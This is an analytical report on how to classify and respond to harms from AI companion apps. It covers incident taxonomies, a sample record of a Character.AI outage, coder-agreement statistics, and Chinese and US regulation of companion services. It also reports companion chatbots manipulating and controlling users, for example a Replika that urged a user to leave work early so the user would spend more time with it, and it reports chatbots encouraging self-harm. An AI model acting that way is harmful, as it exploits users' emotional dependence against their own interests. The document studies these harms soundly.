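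A good category also narrows the choice of remedy. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about harm from a working system used in the wrong setting. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. As a counterexample, they imagine one that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every harm but teach nobody anything.

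### What to sort by

The designer of a taxonomy can sort harms by cause, type of damage, victim or who is accountable. The distress during the Character.AI outage of June 2025 could correctly be filed under "service failure", "anxiety", "users" or "the operator". Sorting by cause would group it with car crashes that followed a fault in driver-assistance software, while sorting by damage would group it with the humiliation of someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake. A safety engineer would learn more from the first grouping, and a therapist from the second.

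### Schemes that sort by cause

Hoffmann works at CSET, the Georgetown research centre whose incident taxonomy was discussed earlier. She closely studied more than 200 incidents, identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, and checked them against a random sample of 200.

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: developers build the system to do harm | AI failure: the system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased output |
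| Misuse: users do harm with it against the developers' intentions | Failure of human oversight: the people supervising the system miss or accept its mistakes |
| Attack: someone does harm by compromising the system | Integration harm: the system works as intended but does damage in its setting |

Integration harm is the least obvious of these. Hoffmann's examples include scheduling software at Starbucks that matched staffing to expected customer numbers and left workers with unpredictable hours. The software worked as intended, and the company probably didn't mean to cause hardship.

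AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, with 89 incidents. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. This shows how much classifying incidents by cause depends on facts that outsiders rarely have.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of risks from earlier classifications, has a simpler causal scheme. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) describe its three axes in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*: which entity caused the risk (a human, an AI or something else), whether that entity intended it, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. These axes are easy to apply but coarse. Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) object in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* that the axes do not separate an algorithm's mistakes from those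 of its developers or of the organisation that adopted it.

### Schemes that sort by damage

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents the AIAAIC repository's own harms taxonomy, designed for the general public as well as for specialists. The taxonomy groups 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. An incident can involve several harms. Each is "actual" if public sources state that it happened, or "potential" if they suggest that it reasonably could.

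The psychological type covers much of the harm to companion users. "Addiction" means emotional or material dependence on a technology. "Alienation/isolation" is a feeling of disconnection from other people, and "anxiety/depression" is a decline in mental health. "Over-reliance" is an obsessive belief in a system's accuracy or other qualities. These definitions overlap, so one distressed user could easily receive three labels. The definition of "over-reliance" includes addiction and anxiety among its results, and the definition of "anxiety/depression" includes addiction among its causes.

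Hoffmann and Frase divide damage into tangible harm, such as a broken arm, which other people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, such as psychological harm, which they usually can't. In the version of their taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, they single out three kinds of intangible harm for recording: harmful content, unequal treatment, and damage to rights or democratic norms. They chose these partly because annotators could judge them with enough certainty, so leaving out psychological harm doesn't mean they thought it was unimportant.

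Two older academic taxonomies also influenced later work. Weidinger and colleagues published one on language-model risks in 2022. Hadan and colleagues summarise its categories as discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Shelby and colleagues drew on 172 research papers for the other, whose categories are representational harms (such as demeaning stereotypes), allocative harms (such as unfair refusals of loans), quality-of-service harms, interpersonal harms and harms to social systems.

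The MIT repository also sorts risks into seven domains, most of which resemble Weidinger and colleagues' categories. They include "human-computer interaction" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The domains mix two principles of classification, since the system safety domain describes what went wrong with the system, while others, such as misinformation, come closer to describing the damage.

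### Schemes that sort by accountability or conduct

Critch and Russell sort harms by the people behind them. Their scheme is a decision tree for harm on the scale of a whole society:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the technology was "bigger than expected". One of their examples is a surprisingly addictive open-source product.
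3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed "willful indifference", which can include accepting mental illness as a side effect of making a profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? The harm is "state weaponization" if they were and "criminal weaponization" if they were not.

Every case reaches an endpoint of the tree because each question has only two answers. The tree is coarser than the five grades of intent described earlier. "Worse than expected" includes both a harm that a simple test would have revealed and one that no reasonable test could have found.

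Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, built the only scheme here that is specifically about companions. They collected six years of posts from Replika's main Reddit forum and extracted the text from users' screenshots, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot:

| Harmful behaviour | Share of harmful instances |
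|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression (disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity) | 25.9% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

People post screenshots that they find striking, so these figures don't show how often Replika behaved badly in ordinary conversations.

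Zhang and colleagues also assign the chatbot one of four roles, based on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that starts and carries out the behaviour is a perpetrator, and one that nudges the user into it is an instigator. If the user starts it, the chatbot is a facilitator when it joins in and an enabler when it only encourages. The roles help distinguish a companion that makes unwanted sexual advances from one that approves of a bad idea the user already had.

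Their first codes mostly described outcomes, such as emotional harm and financial loss. They changed the codes after two researchers tried them on 400 entries and often disagreed. The outcome codes also did not cover things that matter in a relationship, such as manipulation or infidelity. The change suited their material, since a screenshot shows what the chatbot wrote but often not what happened to the user afterwards. It also means their taxonomy has no category for a harm in which the chatbot wrote nothing.

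### One outage in ten schemes

Li and colleagues combined several of these principles. For each of 499 incidents involving generative AI, they recorded the kind of output, up to two affected groups of people, up to two harms, and every technical or human failure that contributed. The table below includes their scheme and shows where the distress of Character.AI's users would fall in each scheme.

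| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Where the outage distress goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | Cause | AI failure, if a service failure counts as a malfunction of the AI |
| MIT causal axes | Cause | Something other than a human or an AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| MIT domains | A mixture | Human-computer interaction, or system failures and limitations |
| Abercrombie and colleagues' AIAAIC taxonomy | Damage | Psychological, probably anxiety/depression |
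| Hoffmann and Frase's taxonomy for the incident database | Damage | Intangible harm, with no category of its own |
| Weidinger and colleagues' risks | A mixture | Harms from human-computer interaction |
| Shelby and colleagues' harms | Damage | Interpersonal harm, as the nearest fit |
| Critch and Russell's tree | Accountability | Outside it, unless the distress was widespread; then "worse than expected" or "willful indifference" |
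| Zhang and colleagues' behaviours and roles | The chatbot's conduct | Nowhere |
| Li and colleagues' record | Several fields | Individual end user; emotional distress; no matching failure |

Most of these entries required some judgment. Researchers use "quality of service" for systems that work worse for some groups than for others, so the term doesn't fit this outage, even though it sounds as if it should. Under the MIT domains, two coders might both follow the definitions and still choose different categories, one describing the failure and the other its effect on people.

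Critch and Russell count harm to individuals as societal when it is sufficiently widespread, but nobody knows how many users the outage distressed, so the harm's place in their tree is uncertain. If the distress was widespread, the choice between the two labels depends on what Character.AI's managers expected.

### When the chatbot does nothing

Hoffmann and Frase's definition of an AI harm appears to exclude outages. It requires an entity that suffers, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm because the train's AI had no part in the crash.

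A server failure looks a lot like a failure to apply a brake. The language model wasn't producing replies during the outage, so the distress couldn't be linked to any behaviour of the model.

But the two cases differ in what happened earlier. The train would have hit the wall whatever its software had done on previous journeys. The user would hardly have minded the outage without her bond to the character, which the character's replies had helped to form. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently, but the AI need not be the only cause. If a less affectionate character would have left the user calm that night, her distress meets this condition.

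The same reasoning would count far too many cases as AI incidents. Suppose a thief steals a user's phone and she lies awake missing her character. Her distress also depends on months of affectionate replies, but it would be strange to record the theft as an AI incident. The word "direct" presumably has to exclude such cases, but Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave open how the AI must be involved.

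Hoffmann's later work provides a better reason to include outages. Her definition of attacks covers harm from an AI system's "(in)action", and the attacks she describes include those meant to stop a system from working. If hackers had taken Character.AI offline, its users' distress would count as an AI harm. It makes little sense to exclude the same distress when the service fails by accident, especially since she counts malfunctions as AI failures. An investigator using her scheme should record the outage as an AI failure and note that the harm depended on the users' earlier bond. The stolen phone is still excluded because the AI system was working normally.

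A planned closure such as Soulmate's is harder to classify, because nothing malfunctions and nobody attacks the system. None of the six mechanisms covers harm from ending a deployment. Integration harm comes closest, but Hoffmann had in mind systems that do damage while they are running.

In reviewing earlier research, Zhang and colleagues note that dependence on a companion can harm people's mental health when the system malfunctions, changes or closes. Their taxonomy can record some of what leads up to this harm. One user asked Replika whether to leave work early, and it said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. They classify this reply as control, and such replies could plausibly deepen a user's dependence. A companion that turns cold after an update would fall under disregard. Only a companion that sends no reply at all falls outside their categories.

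### Users as "third parties"

Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage "to third-parties". In the ordinary sense, a third party is someone outside the dealings between a company and its customer, so the definition would exclude a distressed user but include the sister she wakes with a phone call at one in the morning.

They can't have meant this, because their list includes self-harm, addiction and over-reliance, which mainly affect the user. They probably meant anyone other than the system's makers. An investigator can follow the list and include users, but should then record separately whether each person harmed was a user. Otherwise someone who takes the definition literally will read every entry as an externality.

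Who is found to be harmed also depends on which incidents researchers study. Li and colleagues found that most of their generative AI incidents harmed people who had not used the system, often because someone had made a deepfake of them. They cite a study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the great majority harmed the user. Neither result would be a safe guide to who is harmed by companion apps.

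### Harm that builds up slowly

A user's reliance on a character is harder to enter in a database than an outage, because it develops over months and has no single date. Li and colleagues took their cases from two databases that define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that the event is "sudden". Li and colleagues warn that harms which accumulate over time are unlikely to appear. Hoffmann lists companions' effects on human relationships among the harms that rarely show up as separate incidents.

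The counts support this. Among the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues recorded addiction and over-reliance once each, emotional distress five times and sexualisation 46 times. The single entry for addiction is not evidence that dependence is rare, given OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it.

The databases also depend on someone making the harm public. Hadan and colleagues analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found that AI developers and users had reported few of them. Information about the Character.AI outage came from a government institute that read a public forum, and there would have been nothing to record if the forum's users had suffered in private.

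This biases the databases, which are likely to include a service outage but not the year of growing dependence before it. A reader could conclude that outages are the main problem with companions and that more reliable servers would solve it completely, although better servers would not make users less dependent. Regular user surveys are a better way to find harm that develops slowly. Investigators can record survey results in the same taxonomy, but should mark them as population estimates so that nobody counts each one as a single incident.

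### A new category, an old one or several fields

One way to fix these misfits is to add a category for emotional dependence. Anyone who consults the taxonomy would then see the harm, and lawmakers already talk about it this way. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) groups emotional dependence with delusional spirals and suicide as "emotional and relational harms". Nguyen and colleagues' list of relational harms, described earlier, also includes dependency.

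Much of the distress users feel during a chatbot outage does not belong in a category for dependence. A user can be miserable for a night because she is fond of a character, without any compulsion or loss of judgment. Classifying her as dependent would record a guess about her past as a fact about the outage. New categories also make it harder to compare this year's figures with older ones, unless someone recodes the old cases.

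The opposite solution is to use the existing category of psychological harm. This is accurate, takes no extra work and keeps the figures comparable. However, it hides the information people need to choose a remedy. Of the 69 psychological harms that Li and colleagues recorded, 46 were sexualisation, mostly involving deepfakes. Preventing these harms has almost nothing in common with helping someone whose AI companion has gone offline.

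The third possibility is to record the case in several fields, as Li and colleagues and Hadan and colleagues do. Hadan and colleagues criticise taxonomies that list only types of incident, because they leave out the cause, the responsible party and how the incident came to light. Separate fields also need fewer options than a single list. A form with five kinds of service disruption, three states of the user beforehand (no bond, attachment or dependence) and five grades of intent has 13 options, while a single list with a category for every combination would need 75 (5 × 3 × 5).

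Filling in more fields takes longer, and some will stay empty because nobody knows the answer. Abercrombie and colleagues report that their project took hundreds of hours of volunteer work and might not be sustainable. For companion harms, using several fields is still the best choice. The damage field can keep the old label "psychological", so the totals remain comparable, and coders can record dependence in a separate field only when there is evidence for it.

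### A filled-in record

The following record of the outage uses evidence from earlier sections. Each field has its own confidence rating because an investigator can be sure of the date but unsure of the other fields.

| Field | Entry | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Outage at Character.AI, 10 June 2025 | Forum data from the UK AI Security Institute | High |
| Preceding condition | Attachment in some users; dependence not established | Users' descriptions of withdrawal; no assessment from before the outage | Moderate for attachment, low for dependence |
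| Type of damage | Psychological: emotional distress, with some lost sleep and neglected responsibilities | Users' own accounts | High that it happened, low on how many people it affected |
| Who bears it | Users; effects on other people unknown | The same accounts | High for users |
| Grade of intent | Foreseeable but not looked for | Published accounts of grief after Replika's 2023 update and Soulmate's closure; no internal documents | Low |

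Coders will get the preceding condition wrong more often than any other field, because posts about withdrawal can look like proof of dependence. The form should offer both "not established" and "absent", since they mean different things.

The grade of intent is provisional. An internal message showing that managers discussed the risk and decided to do nothing would change it to "foreseen and accepted". The record should name that kind of document so that whoever updates it knows what to look for.

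Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when information was missing. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision was a mistake and the owner suffered badly. This may be sensible for ranking risks, but it would be a poor rule here, because the worst case in an outage is a suicide, and recording one without evidence would make the data useless for counting real ones. AIAAIC's separate label for potential harm is a safer way to record the danger.

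A record for the hypothetical woman whose app failed at bedtime would be more detailed. Her preceding condition is reliance on the nightly chat to fall asleep, with some evidence against exclusivity. Her damage includes a lost night's sleep and perhaps a day's pay. The lost pay is a tangible harm that an employer could confirm, even though it followed from an intangible one. Her sister's broken sleep needs its own line under the same event. The database would then contain one event, three harms and two people harmed, so anyone publishing a total should state which of these it counts.

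For people who work with other schemes, the investigator can end the record with the matching labels, which are "AI failure" for CSET, "psychological" for AIAAIC and "human-computer interaction" for the MIT domains. These labels all describe the same case, so adding the totals from different schemes would count it several times.

### Checking that two coders agree

If two careful people read the same evidence and fill in the form differently, the figures depend on who did the coding. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators agreed most often about deaths and less often about intangible harm. In one incident, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee real distress.

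A check on the outage record could go like this:

1. Write a definition for every option, with examples of difficult cases such as an outage, a planned closure and a stolen phone.
2. Have two coders practise together on a small part of the collection. Li and colleagues used a random 10%.
3. Give both coders the same evidence for a new set of cases, and have them fill in the forms without seeing each other's answers.
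4. Calculate agreement for each field before the coders discuss anything.
5. Discuss the disagreements, rewrite any definition that caused them, and test the new version on fresh cases.

The calculation has to come before the discussion. Discussion usually produces a single agreed answer, but that answer is weak evidence that the definitions are clear, because one person may have been more persuasive than the other.

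The percentage of matching answers is a misleading measure when a category is rare. Suppose that two coders judge whether each of 100 users was emotionally dependent. They both say yes for 6 and no for 84, and each says yes alone for another 5. They agree on 90% of the cases. But each said no 89 times, so they would have agreed often even if they had been guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

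$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder said yes to 11% of cases, so $p_e = 0.11^2 + 0.89^2 = 0.804$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.49.$$

That is well below the 0.67 that Zhang and colleagues treated as acceptable for their human coders. If the coders had instead agreed on yes for 45 users and on no for 45, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80. Readers therefore need to know how common the category was in the sample to interpret a published kappa.

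The grades of intent need a different calculation, because they have an order. Confusing "foreseen and accepted" with "foreseeable but not looked for" is a smaller error than confusing "aimed at" with "unforeseeable", but ordinary kappa treats both as complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which Abercrombie and colleagues used to test the AIAAIC taxonomy, can take the size of the error into account:

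$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. One common method squares the distance between two answers, so a gap of one grade counts as 1 and a gap of four grades as 16. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing answers. Abercrombie and colleagues needed this flexibility, since their volunteers produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds. They revised definitions as they went, and they expect agreement to improve without ever becoming perfect. At the time, nobody outside the group had tried the taxonomy, so it was still unclear whether newcomers would apply it in the same way.

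Language models can do some of the coding, but they need the same checks. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o their definitions and compared its labels with their own on 2,000 excerpts, getting a kappa of 0.66. They then used it to label the other 33,390. The human coders had found harmful behaviour in 454 of the 2,000 (23%), while the published total implies that the model found it in about 30% of the rest. Since the researchers had chosen the 2,000 at random, the gap suggests that the model labels excerpts as harmful more often than people do. Kappa can be moderate even when a model has a consistent bias like this, so anyone who uses a model as a coder should also compare how often it and the human coders choose each category.

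High agreement between coders does not show that their answers are right. If two coders read that users described "withdrawal" and both tick "dependence", they agree perfectly, but the evidence cannot establish dependence. The test set would expose such shared mistakes if it included a few users whom a clinician had already interviewed and the coders were not told which ones they were.

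## Choosing a response and checking its effect on attached users

The outage record above describes distress that was foreseeable, affected users and followed a service failure. Each of these findings suggests a different response, so one case may need several.

| Finding | Response | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The design causes a harm that the operator foresaw or could have foreseen | Limits on design, such as less relationship-seeking and no resistance to goodbyes | Good for new users' attachment over a month |
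| Users impose a cost on their later selves (an internality) | Limits that users set themselves, and reminders | Good for self-set limits on social media, weak for reminders |
| Other people bear a cost (an externality) | Liability or regulation | Little so far |
| A service disruption causes distress | Duties of continuity, such as notice, export and a way back | One experiment with imagined updates |

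The evidence for design limits comes from the trials that varied chatbots' warmth, in which colder chatbots caused less separation distress and did no measurable harm to health. But each participant had the same chatbot throughout, so the trials did not test the effect of making a chatbot colder after a user has become attached to it. Replika's 2023 update made this kind of change, and it distressed attached users.

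Suppose an app has 100,000 attached users, and suddenly making its characters less warm would seriously distress 3% of them, or 3,000 people. Suppose also that 10,000 people join each month and the cooler design keeps 2% of them, or 200, from becoming dependent. If grief were as bad as dependence, the change would take 15 months to prevent as much harm as it caused. Giving only new users the cooler design would prevent the same 200 cases a month without distressing the 3,000 existing users. Existing users would still be exposed to the warmer design, so the company could offer them the cooler one as an option.

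Reminders either state that the character is artificial, which most attached users already know, or show how long the user has been chatting, which helps only if she wanted to stop sooner. The evidence is better for limits that users set themselves, and comes from the social media experiment described earlier.

A lawsuit can compensate a bereaved family for externalities, but a friend who sees a little less of a chatbot user will never sue. Regulation can cover small losses like this that are spread across many people, but a regulator would first have to measure them.

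### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has gone furthest in regulating AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, is a Japanese translation of all 32 articles.

The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they involve no such interaction. A general assistant that somebody uses for company could therefore be covered. The main provisions are:

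| Subject | Requirement | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages real relationships; no psychological manipulation into unreasonable decisions | 8 |
| Goals | Providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence | 10 |
| Crises | Providers must calm users in extreme distress; if a life is at risk, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | 13 |
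| Minors | No virtual relatives or partners; parental consent for other human-like services under age 14; a special mode with time limits | 14 |
| Data | Users can copy and delete their chats; providers generally need consent to pass them to third parties | 16 |
| Overuse | A prominent reminder that the content is artificial when a user shows signs of dependence; a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use | 18 |
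| Leaving | An easy exit, with no attempt to keep the user talking | 19 |
| Closure | Advance notice, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible | 20 |
| Assessment | A safety assessment at launch, and for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users | 22 |
| Penalties | Where no other law sets a penalty, warnings, suspension and fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers | 30 |

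Article 10 prohibits pursuing dependence as an end in itself, and a company that pursued it for revenue would probably violate the article too. Article 8 also covers companies that never wanted dependence. In the Japanese translation, however, the offence combines flattery, dependence and damage to real relationships, so a companion that makes someone dependent without harming her friendships might be lawful.

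The largest fine is roughly $30,000, which would matter little to a large technology company, so the power to suspend a service is the more serious threat.

The two-hour reminder will miss many dependent users. According to 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), Character.AI's American users spend an average of 75 to 80 minutes a day on the app, which is too short to trigger the reminder. The woman in the outage example could need her character every night without ever seeing it.

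In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well. The measures specially protect minors and the elderly, while a severely dependent 30-year-old gets mainly warnings until she is in crisis.

### How Doubao and Qwen closed their characters

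The measures don't ban AI companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages companionship for the elderly. Yet two of China's largest chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, responded by removing all their custom characters.

*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao told users on Friday 3 July that the feature would end on 15 July, and that Qwen announced the next morning that it would disable human-like and user-created characters on 10 July and its remaining agents on 15 July. The companies had 96 days between the publication of the rules and the date they took effect, but Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice and Qwen gave 6 for the first characters it disabled.

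Doubao's three-month grace period applied only to data. The characters stopped replying on 15 July, and users had until 15 October to save what they could before the scheduled deletion. Qwen's users lost access to their old conversations at the shutdown.

Doubao called the closure a product adjustment, but cost and legal risk probably contributed. 虎嗅网's article explains that users can turn even a work tool into an emotional companion, which makes millions of user-made characters very hard to police. Closing the feature was the cheapest way to avoid that risk. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) also suspected that the companies wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

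### Setting the grief beside the regulators' aim

Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, described the rules as aimed at curbing emotional dependency. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes two Doubao users who were grieving after the shutdown. One was a postgraduate student who had talked for two years to a character from a video game. The other had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The seven steps give them different records:

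| Step | Postgraduate student | Woman with the ex-boyfriend character |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | She felt more worthy and less hurt by other people | She could say what she had bottled up |
| Reliance | Over five hours a day at one stage; attachment clear, dependence not established | Dependence likely: the chatting became an addiction and made her cling to the past |
| Cause of distress | The closure | The closure, on top of an earlier breakup |
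| Intent | Probably foreseen and accepted by ByteDance | The same |
| Who bears it | The user | The user |
| Record | Psychological harm from the removal of a feature | The same, with dependence in its own field |
| Response | Notice, and a way to keep or move the character | The same, with human support before any move |

ByteDance's grade is based on the grace period, which suggests that the company expected users to care about what they were losing. The regulators' policy would have worked just as well if every user had left contentedly, so grief was a side effect for them too. It was foreseeable, because Article 20 shows that they had considered closures.

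The student's grief proves neither that she was dependent nor that the policy was wrong. Some users may have been relieved to be free of a habit, and reporters looking for grief would be unlikely to meet them.

The second woman's case raises more doubt about whether closure achieves the regulators' aim. She moved her data to ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, then paid for another version of her ex-boyfriend on a different service. Neither felt the same, and she would gladly pay to have the original back. She apparently still relied on the character after the closure took it away. One case cannot show how common this is. To find out, regulators would need to know how much former users now chat with AI companions and whether they spend more time with other people.

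### What the laws in California and New York require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

New York also requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California requires this notice only if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind the user every three hours to take a break and to take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

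As enacted, neither law covers outages or closures. An operator could delete every character overnight without breaking either law, provided it had complied while the service was running. China's Article 20 covers closures but sets no minimum notice period.

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares these laws with a draft of the Chinese measures. In her account, American law leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider social lives. The American approach suits users who know what they want but offers much less to those with an internality.

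### Character.AI's ban, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI removed users under 18 from open-ended chat more gradually. On 29 October 2025, it announced that they would lose access by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, a limit it planned to lower over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with the characters.

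If teenagers' use was anything like the American average, the first limit made no difference to a typical user. It would have affected the heaviest users, who probably needed the most time to adjust but had only 27 days. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the ban a good first step but said Character.AI had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users called the ban "absolute hell". Without a comparison between gradual and sudden removal, nobody can say whether the taper helped.

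A year later, every user faced the possibility of losing the service. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared, and linked to a page of support resources. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

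In November, a company called Smirks and Pangs agreed to buy Character.ai for $10 million, subject to higher bids. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that users' chats would move without further consent and that the existing privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that, by their count, it included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some records contained risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users. The states said the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman.

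Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' accounts, characters and chat histories move with the platform so that people can keep using them without interruption, but minors' accounts and data do not. The sale still needed court approval. A hearing was set for 7 and 8 December, and the sale was expected to close around the end of that month.

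When a companion platform is sold, privacy and continuity can conflict. An attached user may badly want her chat history transferred to the buyer, because the character would otherwise forget her, while another user may be horrified that a stranger is buying his confessions. Asking each user would satisfy both, but anyone who missed the message would need a default. The safest default would be to lock the data for a few months and then delete it, so that nobody loses a companion by overlooking an email. Teenagers also need a warning, since those who kept old conversations may lose them in the sale.

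Bankruptcy also weakens liability as a remedy. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that Character.AI wanted to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allowed. A family with a claim might then have to collect from whatever remained of the company, while a new owner kept running the characters.

### Research on planned endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how relationships with AI companions end and how companies could handle these endings better. They collected posts from five Reddit forums, used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to discuss an ending, and analysed about 800 closely. Some relationships ended because of updates, bans or closures, and others because users decided to leave.

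Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. Those who blamed the company for a change often believed the real character was intact but trapped, and tried to rescue it. One user kept loading old conversations into a new chat, knowing the character would "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

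Those who ended the relationship themselves also seemed to find it easier to move on, though many were sad. One followed strict rules, with no last message and no replacement character. Another left after the companion helped her realise she was transgender and come out to the people around her.

Based on these patterns, the researchers propose that companies make endings explicit, help users mourn and move on, present roleplay as practice for real conversations, and direct people towards human relationships. Their sample designs show the companion as a cloud, which naturally forms and disperses. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to consider finishing and later shows her what she has learned.

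They also want companies to assess an update's likely emotional effect before releasing it, and to run the old and new models side by side for a while. In a "sunset mode", the character could talk about the coming change.

No one has tested these designs on users. The forum posts are weak evidence that a clear ending causes acceptance, because people who still hope for a fix write to ask for help, while those who have accepted a loss write to reflect on it. People who choose to leave may also have been more ready to leave than people whose companion disappears.

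The finding about false hope seems to conflict with De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which the option to restore an old version reduced how much users expected to mourn. The results may differ because the option in the experiment worked. A reliable way to restore a character could comfort people, while a vague chance of its return keeps them trying to get it back. A company should therefore either restore the character or say plainly that it is gone.

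The sample design in which the companion proposes the ending could backfire, because some of the distressed users in the study felt that their companion had broken up with them. An invitation from the company, clearly separate from the character, would be less likely to feel like rejection.

### Choices when a service winds down

A company that has decided to close a companion service can still choose how to do it.

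Advance notice has the strongest case, because users can't prepare for a closure they don't know about. 爱范儿 describes Soulmate users who spent their few days of notice explaining the closure to their characters or writing a last scene, in one case sitting on a sofa holding hands until the servers stopped. But notice also makes distress start earlier, and people may spend the remaining days chatting more than ever. That is a reason to offer support during the notice period rather than to keep the closure secret.

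A taper gives people time to find other ways to spend the evening or get to sleep. Staff who monitor it can also see who is struggling. But rationing could make each remaining conversation feel more precious, and users can get around it by opening another app. A company that has run out of money may be unable to pay for a taper. If a company uses one, it should base each person's limit on their recent use, since a fixed two-hour limit wouldn't restrict someone who chats for 40 minutes every night.

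Exporting a chat lets people keep a record of something that mattered to them. Doubao's users had to save theirs through screenshots or shared text, which is impractical for tens of thousands of messages, and a single readable file would be much better. As 爱范儿 points out, though, a chat log preserves what the character wrote but not how it would reply next. Someone who keeps trying to repair the character could also use the file for another attempt. That risk does not justify withholding it, because people have good reasons to want a copy of their own words.

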